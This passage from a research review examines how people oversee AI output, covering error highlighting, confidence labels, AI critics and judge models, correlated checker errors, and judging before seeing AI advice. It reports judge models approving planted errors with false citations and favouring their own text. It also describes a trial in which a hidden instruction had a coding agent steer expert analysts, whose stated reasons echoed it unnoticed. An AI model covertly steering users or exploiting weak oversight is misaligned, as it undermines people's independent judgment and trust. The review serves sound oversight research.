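MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested highlighting on 140 of Accenture's research staff, as Chakraborty (2024), the firm's chief responsible AI officer, reports in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*. Each person had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, starting from text produced by ChatGPT. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* explains that orange marked statements that might be untrue, purple marked terms that matched the prompt and other sources, and blue text below the output listed points from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. One group saw all three colours, another saw only orange and blue, and a control group saw plain text.

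People who saw plain text detected 17% of the omissions, while those who saw orange and blue marks detected 54% and those who saw all three colours detected 48%. The effect on false statements was smaller. The marks cut missed errors by about 24% in the first task and 9% in the second. Orange and blue marks did not significantly lengthen the work, but using all three colours added 43% to the time for the first task and 61% for the second.

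The marks probably helped most with omissions because the blue text listed what was missing. A tool can do that only if it has a reliable account of what should be there, and the tool in the experiment was hypothetical, with people helping an algorithm to place the marks. The article gives no false alarm rate, so the marks may also have led people to delete true statements. The researchers left some planted errors unmarked, which could have shown whether people check less carefully when a passage is unmarked, but the article gives no separate figures for these errors.

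All three groups gave nearly the same answer when asked whether they were now more aware of the errors to look for. Gosline, the MIT researcher on the project, interprets this as overconfidence, according to Stackpole in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*. Alternatively, the marks may have pointed people to errors without teaching them anything about errors in general, in which case the benefit would disappear once the marks were removed.

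A working tool would have to place the marks without human help. One method has a model answer the same question several times and marks the claims that change between answers. *SpanUQ* (2026) sorted 2,000 passages this way and had people check them without knowing the labels. They judged 77.7% of the 291 passages marked as highly uncertain to be false, along with 8.6% of the rest, or about 226 marked passages and 147 unmarked ones. A reviewer who rejected every marked passage and trusted everything else would therefore have a detection rate of 61% and a false alarm rate of 4%.

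Those are good figures for such a mechanical rule, although they come from one fairly small model. The method can't mark the other 39% of the errors because the model makes the same false claim every time. For example, if a model consistently recommended ibuprofen for sore knees, the method wouldn't mark that sentence.

### Signals of how far to trust an answer

A system can also show how reliable the whole answer is likely to be. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Their team in Pakistan had found in an earlier trial that wrong advice lowered trained doctors' scores. In the new study, they gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had planted.

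Half the doctors also received a nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. They first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. They then saw a rating of the specific recommendation, averaged from three models made by different developers, with a traffic light beside it. According to Syfrah's *NCT07328815* (2026), a copy of the trial's registration, the light was red if the rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it reached 100%, and orange in between.

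Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, errors in half the cases had lowered doctors' scores by 14 points, so the nudge may reverse about half of that drop. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it could come from rejecting more bad advice, accepting more good advice, or both. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. Because the researchers wrote the errors into the advice, they may have been unusually easy for other models to detect. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the three rating models may make the same mistake, and the light could be green even though the advice is wrong.

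*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested different kinds of reliability information separately. In the experiment, 272 members of the public judged from a table of facts whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Four of the five groups had help from an AI system that was right 80% of the time. One group saw only the system's answers. A second also learned its overall accuracy, a third saw its confidence in each answer, and a fourth saw how often it had been right about similar people. The system got eight of the 40 answers wrong. The researchers chose these eight so that the reliability figures were suitably low for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four.

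The last three columns of the table show the odds that people followed the AI's answer, compared with people who saw the answer alone.

| What people saw | Correct | AI right | AI wrong, low figure | AI wrong, high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
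| Answer and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Knowing the overall accuracy made no significant difference to the share of correct answers. That makes sense, because the figure is the same for every case and doesn't show which answers to doubt. Both kinds of case-by-case information raised scores by lowering the false alarm rate. The detection rate stayed about the same, because people followed fewer of the wrong answers that came with low figures but more of those that came with high ones. Accepting every answer would have scored 80%, and even the best group got only one more answer in 40 right than that.

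*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), which several of the same researchers wrote for doctors, recommends showing information about similar past cases and says it is especially valuable when the AI is confident but wrong. The original data support this only weakly. People who saw that information followed confident wrong answers more often than people who saw no reliability information. They followed them less often than people who saw confidence figures, but that difference was not statistically significant. The participants were also guessing incomes and got feedback after every answer, which a doctor reading drafts seldom gets.

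The value of a confidence label depends on whether it is accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI system, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. When the labels matched the quality of the advice, the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. When the labels were backwards, with high confidence in wrong answers and low confidence in right ones, the gain was 2 points. With backwards labels, people followed more bad advice, and those who had first got a puzzle wrong usually stuck to their answer when the right one was labelled low confidence.

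### Looking it up

A doctor can also set the signals aside and research the question. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested in *Confirmation Bias* whether doing research helps people judge an AI's answers in fields they don't know. Their experiment is part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than the people or models checking them.

In one study, 106 freelancers in the UK each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or the translation of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read a long answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and adjusted the slider. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI, they set the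 slider one last time. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

The research questions did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, against 74% for people without them, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.19). In the first wave of participants, those with the research questions did significantly worse, but in the second wave they did not. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done slightly better by accepting all of them.

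After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. But people who had the research questions gained as much confidence in wrong answers as people who didn't, and less in right ones.

Participants' accounts suggest why. Many who found nothing against the answer took that as evidence for it. One wrote that nothing they had found "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Participants also had only twenty minutes to find the flaw in an argument about an unfamiliar area of law, and experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's research questions on the wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The doctor with the ibuprofen draft faces a similar problem. A search for ibuprofen and knee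 pain will turn up plenty of pages that recommend the drug. To find the danger, the doctor has to search for ibuprofen with the patient's blood thinner, and a doctor who thinks to do that has already nearly found the error.

Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusion to the simple methods they tested and to questions with two possible answers. They say the results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general, and that experts might show less bias. The experiment also used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Every participant saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research, so the experiment didn't test how they would have done if they had researched first.

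The same paper casts doubt on an earlier success, a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues in which people who could question a language model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people did best when they had not questioned the model at all. Longer conversations were associated with wrong answers. One explanation is that people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

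A made-up example shows how well that can work. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 70%. A model scores 75%. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answer to the others, the score is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85%.

The person and the AI score higher together than either does alone, even though the person caught no errors outside their own knowledge. On harder questions, where the person knows only 5% of the answers, the combined score falls to 76%, barely above the AI's own. A good combined score is therefore weak evidence that the person can oversee the AI on harder work.

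### AI critics and AI judges

A second AI system can read every draft in full. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of AI-written code for human reviewers. Evaluators preferred these critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but they reported some bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

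Whether that division of labour is practical depends on how many false alarms the person has to clear. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) reports a test of how well models check database queries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 64 of 75 defective queries, or 85%, but also five of 15 correct ones. If 40 of 1,000 drafts contained serious errors, a checker with those rates would flag 34 faulty drafts and 320 sound ones. Reading those 354 drafts instead of all 1,000 would still cover most of the errors, which a doctor short of time might welcome. But more than nine in ten flags would be wrong, and the doctor might soon stop taking them seriously. Other models in the test wrongly flagged between 0% and 47% of the correct queries, though with only 15 such queries these rates are very uncertain.

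A poor AI checker can also approve errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted mistakes in data taken from ten documents and had a model check the entries. The model approved 40 entries that the researchers had moved to the wrong row or column, and cited page numbers in support. It also approved three of four pieces of random text, citing a page that was not the source for two of them. Page citations might persuade a busy reviewer not to check the entries.

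The errors a judge model can find depend heavily on the material it is given. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe an AI system that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system answered that the passages didn't allow an estimate, though one of them gave a price per square foot. A judge model given only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, but the same model found the error when it was also given the passages.

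Kumar and colleagues, who work at the company Hosho, measured this across three judge models. If *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, their measure is

(*d* + 1 − *f*) / 2,

which is 0.5 for a judge that guesses. On one large set of claims, the three models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Paying 10 to 17 times as much for a stronger model did not make up for a missing source. In the clinic, a judge that reads the draft reply but not the chart has little chance of noticing a missing blood thinner, however capable it is.

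The judge doesn't need the whole chart, though. In one test, the most relevant 11% of the source gave 98% of the detection that the full source did. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint also reduced false alarms, from 3.36 to 2.88 per sound answer. A human reviewer can then look up the cited sentence, provided the citation is real. Kumar and colleagues report that most of the numerical predictions they drew from their theory failed, so these measurements deserve more weight than the theory.

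Some companies let a model revise its work on a judge's advice before any person sees it. This can make the work worse if the judge lacks the necessary information. On a test of following instructions, answers met 84% of the requirements before revision, but only 70% after the model revised them on the advice of a judge that couldn't see the instructions. Telling the model to revise without advice raised the share to 87%.

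Scientific papers are a harder test, because the evidence against an error may be many pages away. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, each contradicting something else in the same paper, and had two older open-weight models review them. The models caught 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when instructed to cross-check numbers and figures. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway. The models also scored papers with no planted errors, and gave about the same marks to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected as to papers that human reviewers had clearly accepted. Newer models may do much better.

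### When a second model makes different mistakes

Adding a checker helps only if it catches errors that the others miss. Suppose an AI critic catches 60% of faulty drafts and a doctor catches a third. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.67 = 27% of the faulty drafts, and together they catch 73%. If the doctor catches only errors that the critic also catches, together they catch 60%, the same as the critic alone. The share of faulty drafts that both miss is the critic's miss rate multiplied by the doctor's miss rate on the faulty drafts the critic has passed. A hospital can't work out the doctor's miss rate on those drafts by testing the doctor and the critic separately.

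Another copy of the same model is unlikely to be a very independent check. The false claims that went unmarked in *SpanUQ* were ones the model had repeated in every answer, so asking it again would not have exposed them. Models used as judges can also favour their own text over text that people rate as equally good. A model with this preference could approve its own bad draft, or advise against a doctor's sound correction.

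A model from another developer can help, but only with some errors. Detection rates on papers without figures show that the two models in Alharbi's test had very different strengths.

| Planted error | Pixtral-Large | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | 67% | 28% |
| Number that contradicts the results | 36% | 1% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% |

If the two models missed invalid statistical claims independently, at least one would catch 76% of them, more than either catches alone. For contradictory numbers, the second model adds almost nothing to the first. Neither model detected when a paper reported a trend backwards.

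Models that work from the same incomplete record are likely to miss the same problems, even if different developers made them. If they all read a medication list that omits a patient's blood thinner, their agreement that ibuprofen is safe is little more reliable than one model's opinion. A list from the patient's pharmacy would provide a more independent check than another model reading the same record.

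The doctor's review is not fully independent of the critic's either. A doctor who reads "no problems found" before reading the draft may anchor on that verdict. A good critic also makes the remaining errors easier to miss by making them rarer. In a batch of 1,000 drafts with 40 errors, a critic that catches 60% leaves only 16 for the doctor to find. To find out whether the doctor still adds anything, the hospital would have to plant errors the critic is known to miss and count how many the doctor catches.

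## Whether it helps to form a judgment before seeing the AI's answer

A doctor can decide what to do before reading the AI's draft or a critic's verdict, to avoid anchoring on either. In the sore knee example, the doctor would read the patient's message and chart and rule out ibuprofen before opening the draft. This is the simplest change of timing because the AI system stays the same and the doctor only sees its answer later.

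### Why deciding first should help

Anchoring should be weaker when people weigh the evidence before they see an answer. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 312 people made estimates and saw an anchor either before or after the relevant information. Each estimate was scored on a scale where 0 means it equals the anchor and 1 means it is as far from the anchor as the true value is. Scores averaged 0.51 for people who saw the anchor first and 0.68 for those who saw it after the information, so seeing the anchor later reduced its effect but didn't remove it.

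Asking people to decide before seeing the AI's answer is a form of cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, use this term for measures that interrupt quick, habitual judgment as people make a decision and get them to think analytically. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs are examples from medicine.

In one experiment, 199 members of the public looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and reasons immediately. Before seeing the suggestion, others had to commit to an answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

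| Share choosing the right ingredient | When the AI was wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right despite a wrong suggestion, although people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Forcing made almost no difference to the overall score. The averages imply that people under forcing did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% against 72%. The three kinds of forcing gave similar results, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a simple delay.

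In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers alongside the X-ray, while eight recorded their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's. On the findings that radiologists are least likely to dispute, the group that saw the AI's answers from the start was right 96% of the time when the AI was right and 62% when it was wrong. The group that answered first was right 94% of the time when the AI was right and 66% when it was wrong.

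Seeing the AI first therefore gained two points when the AI was right and lost four when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the net gain is

2*a* − 4(1 − *a*),

which is positive when the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. The study was too small to fix that threshold precisely, but it shows how the better order can depend on the AI's accuracy.

The radiologists who formed a judgment before seeing the AI's answer changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 5% of the time. They avoided anchoring mostly by ignoring the AI, which was more accurate than they were (94% versus 90% across all findings).

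*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that also support forming a judgment first. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. The AI's assessment fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Across both experiments, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly if they saw it before giving their own judgment.

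### Seventy clinicians and a mostly accurate AI

A larger medical trial found no such advantage for deciding first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to produce its own analysis of the case, compare it with the doctor's and criticise both.

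In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before answering. In the other, 43 doctors first answered using conventional resources such as medical websites, then gave their answers to the AI and could revise them. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, after revising | 82% |
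| Doctors who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% is the judge-first group's score on its initial answers; the trial had no separate group working without AI. After adjustment, the group that saw the AI first scored 3.0 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), a difference that was not statistically significant. Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. But the interval makes a large advantage for judging first unlikely.

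On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). These decisions were worth only four of the test's 19 points, so the difference is about a third of a point per case. The difference still matters because these are the decisions that affect the patient. Unlike the radiologists, the judge-first doctors did use the AI's advice. After they saw it, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

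The doctors' answers also anchored the AI. The judge-first doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI's supposedly independent analysis tended to repeat them. Everett and colleagues examined a sample of 29 cases from each group. The AI's list included all three diagnoses from a doctor who had answered first in 48% of cases when the AI had seen the doctor's answers, and in 3% when it hadn't. The overlap occurred even though the system was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's input.

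This weakens the AI as a second opinion, because a doctor who has overlooked a diagnosis is less likely to hear about it. The system could avoid this problem by analysing the case independently, storing the result, and revealing it only after the doctor has answered. The trial tested only one way of letting the doctor go first, and probably not the best one. Six doctors in the judge-first group also departed from the procedure, and the system failed to show the comparison of the two analyses in 10% of that group's cases.

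The trial measured doctors' overall performance, not how well they catch the AI's errors. The AI was mostly right, and the researchers planted no errors beyond those it made itself. Anchoring on the answers of a mostly correct AI usually raises the score, so the 85% doesn't indicate how many wrong answers the doctors would have caught.

In an online experiment with 290 people, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared an AI that recommended an answer with one built around the user's own weighing of hypotheses. Overall performance was the same, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before deciding, which changed the mix of errors they made. Experts were as susceptible to this shift as novices.

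### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) made an AI system fail on purpose to study how people catch errors. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The AI's advice was right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third, and never in the fourth. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in testing.

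In a study by Schlicker and colleagues, half the participants saw the AI's verdict before hearing the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the verdict and answered again. In the last block, the final answers of the group that answered first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for the group that saw the verdict first. The researchers had expected the group that answered first to catch more of the AI's mistakes. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last.

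The gap between the groups showed a statistically significant change across the blocks (*p* = 0.037), but this doesn't establish that judging first does harm. The 12.5-point difference in the last block has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27 points, based on the spread of scores in that block. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit from judging first than for harm.

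The judge-first group's initial answers, given before they saw the AI's verdict, were about as accurate in the last block as in the first. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, participants who switched to the AI's answer always replaced a correct classification with an incorrect one. Those participants had first formed an independent judgment, as the advice on anchoring recommends, but did not keep to it.

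Participants' confidence in their first answers also fell from block to block, although their accuracy did not. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the system. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned declining reliability unprompted, and 37.5% reported it when asked directly about changes in the system.

The system's failure in the last block was unusual, since even guessing would have been right about half the time. The researchers also paired each sound in that block with a picture of a different recording, as an extra warning sign, so they can't tell how much of the result came from the mismatch. Because everyone went through the blocks in the same order, tiredness or practice may also have affected the result.

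### What people do when the AI disagrees

An independent first answer protects a reviewer only if the reviewer is willing to keep it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 answers from 27 people whose first choice differed from the AI's. People who were least confident in their first answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, while the most confident switched 36% of the time. The sample is small, but confidence may explain why the same procedure could make the radiologists ignore the AI and the heart-sound group defer to it. The radiologists were reading X-rays, as they do every day, and typically had nine years' experience. Nearly half of the heart-sound group had no professional experience, and the group rated its own listening skills as middling on average.

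Experience can't be the whole explanation, because it made no difference to the results within the heart-sound trial. Experts can also move a long way towards a machine's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists first estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw the AI's figure and moved about halfway towards it, so an initial estimate of 40% would typically become about 50% if the AI said 60%. Moving halfway is sensible if the two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, but it also means adopting half of any large AI error. The AI's influence seemed stronger under time pressure.

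What people know about the AI's accuracy matters too. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly and the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's. If *r* is the AI's accuracy, the two disagree in a share

0.8(1 − *r*) + 0.2*r*

of cases. The first term covers the cases where the doctor is right, and the second those where the AI is right.

| AI's actual accuracy | Disagreements per 100 cases | Doctor right in |
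|---|---|---|
| 96% | 22 | 3 (14%) |
| 90% | 26 | 8 (31%) |
| 60% | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| 50% | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| 0% | 80 | 80 (100%) |

A doctor who believes the AI is right 96% of the time should expect to be wrong in most disagreements, so deferring to it is reasonable. Deferring becomes a mistake only once the AI gets worse. The doctor can't tell from any single case that this has happened, but could suspect it from the number of disagreements, which rises from 22 to 80 per 100 cases.

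Few people keep such a count in their heads, but software can. If doctors record their answers before seeing the AI's, a hospital can track how often the two differ and investigate when the rate jumps. If doctors see the AI's answer first, the hospital has no record of what they would have concluded without it. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers may be better able than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction, although their trial didn't test this kind of monitoring. Judging first could therefore help a hospital detect a failing system even if it doesn't improve doctors' final answers.

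Whether a doctor forms a judgment before or after seeing the AI's answer matters less if the doctor later finds out what happened to the patient and can correct a wrong impression. In two experiments with 105 and 118 participants, *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors make such corrections.

### Whether later evidence undoes a wrong label

Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The doctor chose whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it.

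After the last patient, the doctors rated how well the drug worked for each type of patient, from 0 to 100. The researchers used the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Useful drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | – |
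| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' choices made the AI's labels look right. They gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients but only 17 of the others. At the stated recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would get better. The difference arose because more of the "highly sensitive" patients had received the drug, but a doctor who looked only at how many recovered in each group would conclude that the AI was right. To find the error, doctors had to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients.

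That explanation doesn't work for the useless drug, because patients recovered equally often with or without treatment. The average doctor left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of them would have recovered anyway. Yet doctors rated the drug well above zero for both groups, and higher for the patients the AI had marked as sensitive.

Some of the overestimate may come from the rating scale. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients are close to 70, the recovery rate among treated patients, so some doctors may have reported how often treated patients got better instead of how much the drug helped. This wouldn't explain why the ratings differed between the two labels.

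The AI's label always came before the doctor's decision, so the experiments don't compare this order with the reverse. They also had no group that worked without labels and no group that got labels from a human colleague, and the doctors had no patient history. Vinas and colleagues point out that participants probably assumed someone had already validated the system. The results still suggest that feedback alone won't reliably correct a wrong first impression, even when it arrives after every patient.

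### Writing the note before reading the AI's

Most of this research concerns labels, numbers or diagnoses. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, 2026) studied longer text. First-year medical students at Yale examined an actor playing a patient and wrote up the visit. An AI system produced a note from a recording of the visit, and 47 students volunteered to revise their notes after reading it. Senior students scored the original and revised notes without knowing which was which.

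The AI's notes made little difference to the quality of the students' notes. The clearest change was in the chief complaint, the short statement of why the patient came, where the average score fell from 69 to 60 out of 100 (*p* = 0.05). A full score required the duration of the symptoms, which only eight of the 47 AI notes gave in that section. The number of students with a fully acceptable entry fell from 21 to 16 after revision, so some students seem to have replaced a good entry with a shorter, incomplete one, even though they had written their own first. More than half of the students agreed that the AI's note left out important details, so they did not accept it uncritically.

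Talwalkar suggests that the notes changed so little because the students had formed their own judgments before reading the AI's version. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group that started from the AI's note. Most of the students' own notes were also good to begin with, which left little room for improvement. Nine of the 12 students with the lowest scores did better after revising, and eight of the 12 with the highest did worse, but some such change happens by chance whenever people are scored twice.

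Writing the whole note first also loses the time an AI draft is meant to save. Two thirds of the students thought the AI's note would be helpful as a first draft, which is how doctors normally use these systems. A doctor answering messages could instead jot down the essentials before opening the draft, such as "blood thinner, no ibuprofen, examine this week". That would take a few seconds and give the doctor specific things to look for in the draft, but none of these experiments tested it.

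## Whether taking part in an agent's work keeps people in charge of it

A doctor answering a message makes one or two important decisions and can note them down before opening the draft. Someone working with an agent may face dozens, many of which nobody could list in advance. People who favour early intervention want a person present when these decisions come up and expect that person to control them. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this as the usual assumption about experts, in which the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested the assumption in a randomized trial.

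### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 people who work in causal inference, which means estimating causes and effects from data. Each played the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative and worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour. The cooperative subsidises a voluntary advisory service. The analyst had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to every farm or closing it. The board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%.

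Along the way, the analyst faced four choices with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost;
- compare farms' results after adjusting for other differences between them, or compare how results changed over time;
- cover the whole membership or only the farms that enrolled;
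- count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more.

Such choices can change the answer. For example, if the service helps small farms more than large ones, counting every farm equally gives a larger average gain than weighting farms by production.

For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the participant's agent would favour. The agent had an instruction, hidden from the participants, to make an honest case for that option without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the participants suspected this.

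Because the side the agent took was random, analysts who ignored it would have agreed with it about half the time. On the four analytical choices, the analysts in the study agreed with it 86% of the time. They therefore chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when it favoured the alternative, a difference of about 72 percentage points.

| Effect of the agent's side on | Percentage points | *p* |
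|---|---|---|
| The four analytical choices | +72 | < 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Making a recommendation at odds with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Dropping a position already taken | +53 | < 0.001 |

The effect on the final recommendation was not statistically significant, though a trial of 50 people can easily miss an effect of that size. The agent also influenced the recommendation indirectly, because the four earlier choices shaped the estimate it relied on. In an exploratory analysis, the sides the agent had taken on those choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst could therefore resist the agent at the last step and still reach a conclusion that earlier coin flips had largely settled. This supports paying attention to early decisions, but the analysts were present for all of them.

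Analysts who had taken a position dropped it 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other side, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) ("Experts follow the agent without noticing"). The effect was 53 percentage points, which implies that about 7% switched when the agent agreed with them. In the heart-sound trial, too, people who formed their own view first often gave it up.

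In 77% of the decisions, however, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one, so the 60% figure probably rests on few cases. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Herdagdelen and colleagues think many analysts had no opinion yet when the agent offered one.

### A choice nobody can mark wrong

Both options were defensible, so the trial measured deference and can't give an error detection rate. For the same reason, as KIberblick points out, a later review that looks only for mistakes would not find the agent's influence.

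The cooperative's board could receive opposite advice from two equally careful analysts because of a coin flip, and would believe that each recommendation was an expert's independent judgment. This is a problem even if the two methods are equally good and an analyst loses nothing by accepting a competent argument for one of them.

The trial assigned the agent a side at random, but agents also favor certain choices when nobody assigns them one. With no assigned side, this agent made the same five choices in 91% of test runs. If ten teams used it and deferred to it, their results would agree, and readers might mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. Anthropic's researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, according to the Chinese news report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* ("AI quietly leads experts astray"; 凤凰网, 2026).

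The analysts' accounts of their decisions hid most of the agent's influence. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. This needn't be dishonest, since someone persuaded by a good argument may see no reason to say where it came from. But it makes written reasons weak evidence of independent thought. If a hospital or company asks reviewers to explain each approval to ensure that they actually review the work, the explanations may just repeat the agent's arguments.

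The trial used one task with synthetic data. Its agent was instructed to take sides, so an ordinary agent might have less influence. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years or less of experience as analysts. Research experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how much the agent swayed them, although only large differences would be detectable in a group of 50. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The trial varied only which side the agent took, so it doesn't show whether a persuasive human colleague would have had the same effect.

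Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first, though the trial tested neither idea. The second may help less than hoped, because many analysts gave up a view they had already stated. Turner would write the first into the agent's standing instructions, requiring it to point out such choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently.

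A precise brief may also help. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) studies how agents' prior leanings affect the analyses they choose. In one of its medical experiments, the agent could adjust for follow-up visits and medication use. Both come after the exposure under study, so adjusting for them can hide part of its effect. The researchers tried stating in the prompt that they wanted the total effect, then added that these two measures came after the exposure. They conclude that a user who knows the right analysis and specifies it may reduce the influence of the agent's leanings. The cooperative's analysts had a harder problem because no option was simply the right one. They could have stated a preference in the brief only if they had formed one before starting.

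### Fewer serious flaws

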